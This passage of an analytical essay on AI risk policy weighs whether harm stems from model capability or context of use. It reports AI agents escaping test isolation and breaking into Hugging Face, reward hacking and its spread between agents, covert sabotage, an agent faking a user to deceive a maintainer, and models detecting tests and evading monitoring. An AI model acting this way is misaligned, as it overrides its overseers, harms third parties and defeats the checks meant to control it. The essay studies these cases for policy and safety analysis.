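This supports the context view up to a point, because a developer can reduce the danger by changing the test environment. But a stronger model may find opportunities its developer didn't know about, so an environment that safely contained an earlier model may not contain it. Korzekwa warned that a model without internet access might still escape by manipulating staff or exploiting hardware flaws.

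### Rivals' reactions

A capability can also do harm through how others react to it. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" contest in which the company whose models are the best AI researchers keeps getting further ahead. A competitor that thinks it is losing might skip safety tests to catch up. A government that fears a rival country's model might try to steal or sabotage it. Either could happen before the model has done any useful work.

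Rivals' reactions give the capability view the least support, because rivals respond to what they believe a model can do and won't respond to a powerful model they haven't heard of. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq after arguing that it had weapons of mass destruction, which it turned out not to have. Similarly, a company could start a race by exaggerating what a mediocre model can do.

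Keeping models secret also has drawbacks. METR wants developers to disclose dangerous capabilities so that the public can prepare, although it accepts that secrecy gives some protection against theft. Secrecy also might not calm rivals, who may assume the worst about a company that reveals nothing.

### Harm that a useless model would also do

Some harm occurs before release but does not come from the model's capabilities. A developer may train a model on books copied without permission, and the training uses a lot of electricity.

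We can distinguish these harms from harms of capability by asking which would remain if training had produced a useless model. The writers would have the same complaint about their books, and the power stations would have burned the same fuel. But a thief would have nothing worth stealing, employees would have no powerful tool to misuse, and the model couldn't break into anything. It could provoke rivals only if they didn't know it was useless.

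Copyright infringement and pollution during training are therefore not evidence for the capability view. Larger training runs tend to use more electricity and produce more capable models, but a developer with a more efficient method can reach the same capability with less power. These harms also call for different remedies than theft of the weights does. A tax on electricity might reduce pollution, for example, but it would not protect the weights from thieves, which calls for better security.

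### Does testing count as use?

People who hold the context view can reply that a developer who trains, tests or stores a model is already using it, so any harm it causes before release still comes from use.

US judges faced a similar question about guns. A federal law imposed extra punishment on people who used or carried a gun in connection with a drug crime. In *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, under the law as it then stood, a criminal had to actively employ a gun to have used it. Keeping one nearby was not enough, even if he had hidden it ready for a confrontation. The Court objected that the lower court's broader test made "use" "virtually synonymous" with possession.

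By that standard, testing a model is use, because the testers run it for a purpose. Delaney and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice also counts a developer's own use of its model as use. Training is harder to classify. During part of it, the model may attempt tasks with real tools, which looks like use, but during another part it only learns to predict text, and nobody is using it for anything yet. Storing the weights, like keeping a gun in a drawer, is possession rather than use.

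If tests and internal work count as use, the causal claim still holds for most of these routes. A thief, an employee or a tester has to run the model before its capability can do direct harm. Rivals' reactions are an exception, since they require only a belief about the model.

But this reply undermines Perault's conclusion that lawmakers should leave development alone, because rules on use would then have to cover a developer's tests, including which networks the model can reach and who is watching it. The context view gives no reason to exempt developers until they release a model, but it can help lawmakers design these rules, since the same test is safer on an isolated computer than on one connected to the internet.

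Theft remains a problem under either definition. The thief's use does the harm, but regulators are least likely to reach the thief. To prevent that harm, they have to set rules for how developers guard model weights, even if nobody is using them, much as the NRC requires a licence just to store enriched uranium.

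## What did the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test models show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The incident is unusually direct evidence that AI can do harm without being deployed as a product. People who have studied the break-in disagree about whether the main cause was the model or the way OpenAI tested it.

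### A hacking test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to attack a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to learn what the models could do. It relied instead on isolation: the agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI meant them to work without contacting one another.

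ExploitGym's creators say that some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI checked its records and found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

Impossible tasks also keep agents working longer. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the discussion, so the figures can't fully separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long run.

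Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They got past their isolation, set up an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face's staff had trouble analysing the attack because commercial models refused to help. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

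### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' messages and reasoning at its offices for six days. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

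In its first statement, OpenAI said the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think most agents instead wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the specified flaw. They hoped data on Hugging Face would help them get past this check.

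The investigators classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. For about 60%, the main goal was to understand the scoring, and for about 30% it was to get answers or records of other agents' attempts. The break-in gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

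These percentages are less certain than the number of agents. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, and the investigators suspect that it described the other agents too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

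The agents' written reasoning is clearer evidence that they recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

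Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the investigators' findings. A model can therefore do this kind of damage without aiming to hurt the victim, if it pursues a goal and gives too little weight to other people's property.

### A warning shot or an open door?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It argued that its models had become powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to break through several computer systems unless safeguards stopped them, and that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and added that the incident might be the last such warning.

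In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick argues that OpenAI is to blame because it disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another business to harm without any outside oversight. The security specialist Dan Guido called the break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams, another security specialist, said that a company reporting a model's escape may be admitting that it built the enclosure wrong.

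Klonick also points out that OpenAI's account is flattering. A company that hopes to go public may prefer a story about a model too clever to contain over one about careless engineering. Klonick notes that most AI rules do not cover internal use, and wants companies to report incidents, let auditors inspect their containment, meet security standards for internal tests and pay for harm to outsiders.

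OpenAI's later technical report gives Klonick's argument more support than it had in July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this, but the leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant it was |
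| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing a shared service during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity knocked that service offline | OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known ways of misusing it and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents got past their isolation again | OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July |

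OpenAI has a system that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous plans, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

Klonick concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The table only partly supports this. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found new ones within about a day of the restart, using flaws unknown to the software's maker. Klonick was writing a month before OpenAI published these details. OpenAI was careless about the warnings, but the agents still needed considerable skill to get out.

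There is also a case for switching off the safeguards, as AISI does when it wants to measure what a model can do. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, adds that AISI had found ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, so leaving them on might not have been enough. But a developer who removes one layer of protection needs to be surer of the others. Schneier (2026) observes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that without safety filters, nothing discouraged the models from trying to break out.

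### Would a weaker model have done it?

One way to compare these explanations is to imagine changing one factor at a time and ask whether the break-in would still have happened.

A much weaker model would probably have failed. The agents had to discover and combine several unknown flaws in well-maintained software, which models could not do reliably until recently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller incident that supports this. OpenAI told a model to post some results only on Slack, which it uses for internal messaging, but the task's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its isolation and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI says earlier models were less persistent and did not find a way out.

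Some of the agents' skill came from working together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A supporter of the context view could fairly say that OpenAI created this extra capability by running thousands of agents at once on a service they could all reach. But a group of much weaker agents would have had fewer discoveries to share.

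### Would better containment have prevented it?

Almost by definition, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face if the isolation had held, however skilled they were. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have built isolation that good before it knew about the flaws.

OpenAI could at least have contained the agents better. They escaped through a service that let them install software during the tests. After the incident, OpenAI removed that service from the research environment altogether, which suggests that the company could have managed without it. OpenAI also said that its new controls slowed down research, so convenience was probably part of the reason it didn't use the safer containment available in July.

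Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Thousands of agents need to find only one gap, so a developer has to close every gap, including those nobody has discovered. Comparing AI to a hammer leaves out the way greater capability can make AI harder to contain.

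### Would a more honest model have done it?

A model as skilled as OpenAI's could have reported that its task was impossible and stopped, and Hugging Face would then have been safe even with poor containment. Neither the model's skill nor the gaps in its isolation explain why so many agents attacked, so propensity must be part of the cause.

The two models in the attack allow a rough comparison. OpenAI says the internal research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. Both took the test with reduced safeguards, but Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the internal model and about 5% to Sol. Sol's agents still did some harm. One repeated an attack that another agent had discovered, and a second copied private data into a public dataset.

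This comparison suggests that something other than size mattered, but it doesn't show that the difference was propensity. Models of the same size can differ in skill, and in its first statement OpenAI called the internal model "even more capable" than Sol. The percentages also depend on how many agents ran on each model. An agent running on the internal model was 19 times as likely to take part if OpenAI launched equal numbers on each, but no more likely if 95% of all the agents ran on the internal model. OpenAI removed some figures about the launches from the investigators' report.

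The training records are better evidence. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it later found that training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designer did not intend. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so each success could teach the model to try something similar.

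OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. These trends don't prove that training caused the break-in, but they show that the behaviour had been increasing for weeks before ExploitGym provided an opportunity for it.

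Some agents refused to take part. One saw the messages about Hugging Face and wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not join. These agents presumably ran on the same models as the attackers and had much the same skills, so their refusal is hard to explain by a difference in capability. They may have refused because of small differences in what they had read, or by chance.

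Sol's behaviour in another test suggests that the problem extends beyond one unusual prototype. OpenAI reports that when AISI gave Sol internet access for a hacking exercise, the model took two actions that AISI had not approved. In one, it used a login that another company's agent had left exposed. AISI had not clearly told the agents what they could do online, and it thinks this may have contributed.

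### Changing the instructions

Propensity also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the simpler setup it uses for research models. This strongly supports the context view. But OpenAI had already cut off access to the internal model by late July, so these experiments may have used other models that were easier to restrain.

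Even a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of starting an attack may not be enough when many agents are running. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of starting an attack. On average, 200 will start one. If better instructions reduce the chance to 0.01%, the average falls to two, but there is still about an 86% chance that at least one agent will start an attack (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86). The 86% figure assumes the agents act independently. In July they did not, and hundreds of agents soon joined in after one agent's discovery.

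So the harm probably required a skilled model, a gap in containment and an inclination to cheat, which means Klonick and OpenAI can both be right about what they emphasise. Klonick has the stronger argument about what OpenAI could have fixed in July, because the company could have stopped the tests after the June alert but did not know how to make its models reliably honest. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune that nobody else knows how to prevent such behaviour either.

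### Another escape in September

OpenAI's technical report described the July incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. A few weeks later, another model got out of its enclosure under different circumstances.

On 20 September, OpenAI was training a model to search for information. The model was meant to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). In its safety case for this training, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company admitted that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls.

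OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

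The September incident is weaker evidence of harm than the July one, because the reports describe unauthorised access to a chatbot and no damage to anyone. It is better evidence about containment, because OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening its isolation measures after a very public failure, and a model still found a gap. That could mean that strong models are hard to contain or that OpenAI is bad at containing them, and two incidents at the same company aren't enough to tell which.

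According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has counted 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to OpenAI. But faking a result is much less serious than breaking into another company, and it is hard to tell how often these incidents happen without knowing how many times agents behaved properly.

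### Harm before release and harm from capability alone

The July incident shows that models can do harm before release. The internal model did most of the damage to Hugging Face, although it had no customers and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it for research. Under Perault and Howard's distinction between use and development, the claim that harm always comes from use is therefore false, unless testing a model counts as using it.

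The incident does not show that capability can do harm on its own. OpenAI was running the agents, had given them computers and large budgets, and had asked them to attack a practice target. Since July, the company has kept the internal model encrypted in restricted storage, where it can't break into anything unless someone steals it or starts running it again.

Wijk and colleagues also did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm under other circumstances. They found a few signs of restraint. For example, one agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). But they also found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In the same three days, a more capable model with the same propensities could have done more damage, and a more scrupulous model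 might have done none.

Hugging Face had not chosen the model, its instructions or its tools, and did not know the test was taking place. It could strengthen its own defences, but only OpenAI could have changed the conditions the agents ran under.

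## Does the premise hold for misuse but fail for misalignment?

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The comparison between AI and hammers assumes an attacker who wanted to do harm, and this case had none. The premise may therefore hold for misuse but not for misalignment, where a model pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user intended.

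### A fraudster chooses the setting

A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails chooses the victims, builds the fake bank page and decides when to send the messages. The model only writes what he asks for. If he had asked the same model for party invitations, nobody would have lost money. Rules on use suit this case because they apply to the person who made the harmful choices.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that the risk of prosecution, or of losing an account, may deter people from misusing a hosted model. They suggested that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also count students who cheat on their homework as misusers, though not malicious ones. A school can set rules against such cheating and punish students who break them, even though a model can't detect whether a question is part of someone's homework.

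Deterrence won't stop everyone, since a terrorist who expects to die has little reason to fear prison. But police can still look for a person who is planning an attack, and suppliers can refuse to serve them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their 2024 essay is "primarily about misuse". They thought its argument also applied, "less strongly", to many other failures, including accidents and reward hacking, but they did not analyse those cases in full.

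### What changes when nobody intends the harm

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to reduce the company's computing costs, and the agent deletes another team's backups. A law against sabotage would not have prevented this, because no person chose to destroy the backups.

The law could still hold the company liable for its carelessness, which would give other companies a reason to supervise their agents. But if the agent's behaviour came from its training, the company can't correct it, while the developer might be able to. So the law can still deter, but it is more likely to deter developers than their customers. This is awkward for Perault, who wants lawmakers to regulate use and leave development alone.

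In the phishing argument, the user has information about the fake bank page that the model lacks. With misalignment, the model may instead have information that its overseers lack. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes tests in which AISI gave Mythos Preview a record of work already partway towards sabotage. The model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly. Someone who relied on the model's own account of its work would have been misled.

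A model can also change its own setting. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in a November 2026 lecture. In an AISI test earlier that year, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. To get past a human maintainer, it hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and vouched for the first agent's request. The first agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

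An official assessing this test in advance might have listed the agent's tools and the websites it could reach, but probably not the fake customer, because the agent added that itself. Officials already have to guess how people will misuse a model. To account for misalignment, they also have to guess what the model will do to its surroundings.

### Breaking the link between capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misalignment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the fear that AI systems will gain more and more power as they become more capable, and that people will then lose control of them.

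This chain from capability to power to harm can be broken at either link. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on the second link and try to align the system so that it won't use its power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would break the first link by limiting what AI systems are permitted to do.

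One of their methods is the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives a person or program only the access its task requires. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and the bank blocks any payment above £5,000 until an employee approves it. However clever the agent is, it can't send £1 million to a stranger in one payment without that approval. The company doesn't need to know the agent's goals, which is a great advantage when nobody can reliably determine them.

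In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold, and designs that let people reverse an AI system's actions. Simpler, more reliable AI systems could monitor more capable ones. They don't want a human to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them, or competitors with fewer checks would win the business.

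They expect organisations to adopt such limits largely out of self-interest. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so they think an AI that takes orders too literally would fail long before it could do great damage.

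A more deceptive system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and although better AI will make deception easier, it will also help them detect it. If a model does misbehave, many of the defences against human attackers will also work against it. For example, a well-protected power station is harder for either a person or an AI to break into.

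Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Research can't resolve the chance of nuclear war in the same way.

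Their approach to misuse supports their approach to misalignment. To judge whether a request is malicious, a model would need a great deal of information about the user, perhaps including private files. The 2025 essay objects that giving a model this access would violate the principle of least privilege and create new ways for personal data to leak. The access would also give a misaligned model more information it could use to cause harm.

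### Access that nobody granted

The paperclip example concerns power that people hand over. An owner won't trust a reckless robot with a bigger job, but an agent that gets into a computer on its own can gain power without that trust. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, reached the internet without permission.

An invented example shows why this matters for the chain. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned. An aligned model, which doesn't try to get around its limits, has a 1% chance of gaining dangerous power by accident. A misaligned model looks for gaps in those limits and has a 30% chance. The average chance across all ten models is 3.9%. An analyst who assumes that misalignment and power are unrelated would multiply 10% by 3.9% and estimate a 0.39% chance that a given model is both misaligned and powerful. The true figure is 10% of 30%, or 3%, almost eight times as high.

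Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained by reinforcement learning (repeated attempts, with rewards for success) to pursue one goal over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended situations. That prediction looks weaker after 2026, when agents that OpenAI had trained to be persistent found previously unknown flaws in well-maintained software.

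Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Controlling AI systems is much easier if they are no more capable than people with AI assistance. Claude Opus 4.6 has since raised about three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a poor test because people often give money voluntarily. An experiment in which an AI tries to persuade a guard to unlock a door would be more informative.

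Least privilege is still a reasonable idea. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service that the company later removed, so applying the principle more strictly might have stopped them. But the 2026 evidence suggests that the first link will be harder for developers to break than the essay implied, and harder still as models get better at finding gaps.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. Two months later he opened the Toronto lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make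 the important decisions on Earth, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military alone.

He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. A few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

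Christiano's reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a model that succeeds by fooling its grader learns to do that instead of helping. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he argues that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence, because doing so would help them get what they had been trained to pursue. A person who can switch an agent off could stop it from getting a high score.

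Christiano fears that this problem will grow quickly once AI can do AI research without people, which he thinks could produce superintelligence within months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, on the present course, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for humans to control. Being confined there might restrict the system's permissions at first without necessarily limiting its ability to find a way out.

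These probabilities are personal judgements. In September, Christiano estimated a 4% risk over one year and 15% over three, and said his figures did not come from a precise or stable model. His one-year estimate then more than doubled in about ten weeks. He had reasons to change his mind, including hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, but an estimate that changes this quickly is a poor basis for a law with a numerical threshold.

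The argument about training is better supported than the forecasts. OpenAI found that it had rewarded its own model for cheating, and attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during training. There is much less evidence that cheating on tasks leads to a lasting pursuit of power. *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), an article in the Canadian publication BetaKit, reports that in October Christiano himself described the Hugging Face incident and similar events as "very small-scale harms". He thinks that much more powerful systems with the same kind of training might do irreversible harm.

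Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all the small-scale evidence and still doubt that any company would let such a system become powerful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a developer's restrictions would hold against a system that was better than the developer's staff at finding ways around them. Experience with weaker models can't settle this, because the restrictions might fail only when the model is more capable than the people overseeing it.

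### A 2023 proposal to test for both

Researchers had anticipated part of this problem before either essay appeared. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for both dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or deceiving people, and the propensity to use them harmfully. They used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Christiano was one of the 21 people who wrote the paper.

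"Model evaluation for extreme risks" offers a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". A model that could help to build a biological weapon would count as dangerous even if the developer had never seen it misbehave and had no malicious customers. To release such a model, the developer would need strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that the model would behave as intended.

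This rule lets a developer postpone asking where the threat will come from. The same hacking skill could serve a criminal or a model trying to escape, so one capability test provides a warning about both. McDermid and colleagues likewise class both evading human control and explaining how to make bombs under upstream safety, although the first is mainly a worry about misalignment and the second about misuse.

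Shevlane and colleagues criticised rules based only on the setting, such as the list of high-risk applications in the draft EU AI Act. They argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in an area that seems safe. For example, a model that a school uses harmlessly as a homework helper might also be able to break into computers. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tools for assessing both the setting and the model's capabilities, and they recommended that developers increase a model's exposure to the outside world gradually as evidence of its safety accumulates.

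Testing capability is the easier half of the proposal. Breaking into a test network once is enough to show that a model can do it, but a model that behaves well in a hundred tests might still act differently elsewhere.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A large set of experiments in November 2026 showed how much a model's conduct can vary. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave AI agents programming problems in which one test contained a mistake, so a correct solution always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

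Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% cheated when they could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Even a very slight temptation could lead agents to cheat. Vaid added one sentence to some agents' instructions, saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one still copied it.

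Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated on purpose in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the proportion of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%.

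The neighbour may not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%, because agents with a cheating neighbour may also have been working on a problem that was easier to cheat on. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence that the setting caused the difference.

Different models also behaved differently in the same setting. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. It was probably capable of cheating, since it had noticed the fault and GPT-4.1, a much older model, could manage the cheat. But this doesn't mean Claude models are generally more honest. Vaid tested only one of them, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats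 far more often than an OpenAI model.

Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and a wrong answer would hurt nobody. The experiments provide evidence about how rule-breaking spreads but not about AI takeovers.

### What this does to both views

Vaid's results support the context view in one important respect. If a single sentence can change how often a model breaks a rule, nobody can describe its propensity to do so without describing the setting. Vaid concludes that tests of one agent at a time miss this kind of misalignment, and he proposes two changes that don't require a different model. Safety tests should let agents see one another's graded work, and a system should accept code only after it has passed hidden tests.

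But the relevant setting is much more specific than the ones regulators usually have in mind. A law that distinguishes hospitals from clothing shops would treat all of Vaid's agents alike, since they were all writing code. The difference was in a shared file, most of which the agents wrote. A company's setting could therefore go from safe to dangerous in an hour without any human changing anything.

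The capability view does not explain these results well either. GPT-4.1 is far less capable than Claude Opus 5.5, yet it was much more likely to cheat. Two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Limiting capability would not have prevented any of this cheating, although it could reduce the damage a cheating model does. Some of the risk comes from propensity, which a test of the model's skill or intended use would miss.

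A further difficulty is that a test is itself a setting, and a model that recognises it may behave better there than anywhere else. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that this was most common in the tests that mattered most for human control, including tests of whether the model would resist being shut down.

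In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that developers are losing the ability to find out how models act when they don't detect that they are being watched. If so, future tests will make models seem aligned whether or not they are. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system must first prove itself on minor tasks. They expect a paperclip robot to fail its early trials, but that assumes the robot doesn't detect the test.

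On the other hand, a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching may be safe under constant monitoring. Similarly, a driver who slows down only for speed cameras does little harm on a road full of them. The danger comes when the monitoring fails or the model discovers gaps in it, so operators who rely on monitoring need to prevent both.

### Two threats and two places to act

The source of the threat and the place to act are separate choices, which gives four broad approaches.

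| Main worry | Act on the context | Act on the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Resilience: email scanners, repaired software and checks on orders of dangerous materials | Non-proliferation: keep the capability away from people who might misuse it |
| Misalignment | Restricted permissions: limited access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs | Limits on capability: hold back more capable models until developers can control them |

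Many people combine the context view with a focus on misuse, because when a person does the harm, that person's choices are an obvious place to intervene. Perault's hammer attacker and the fraudster with his fake bank page both fit the top left of the table. So do Narayanan and Kapoor when they recommend resilience and reject non-proliferation.

Anthropic shared the worry about misuse but drew a different conclusion, withholding Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking skills. EleutherAI and its collaborators went further and tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. Someone who sees human attackers as the main danger can therefore still want precautions based on what a model can do.

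Christiano belongs mostly at the bottom right. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, though he admits that few people share this view. Constantin reports that he thinks AI companies' security is too weak to protect their methods, so if they later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal those methods and race ahead. His concern about misalignment has therefore led him to worry about proliferation too, because slowing down works only if others can't take the lead.

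Permissions restrict a misaligned model without making it less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them even though they think catastrophic misalignment is speculative, while others favour them because they take misalignment very seriously.

### Mythos Preview as a loss-of-control risk

Most reports on Mythos Preview focused on what hackers might do with it. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in April 2026, Verma and Tkeshelashvili argued that policymakers should instead see it mainly as a loss-of-control risk. They were more concerned with what the model might do by itself when given a hard goal, some freedom and constraints with gaps.

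Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own documents. An early version of the model escaped from a restricted environment and then described on public websites how it had escaped. When asked to end one test, the model shut down several. It also searched for passwords and tried to get permissions it hadn't been given. Anthropic said that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that the final model was greatly improved but not entirely free of such behaviour.

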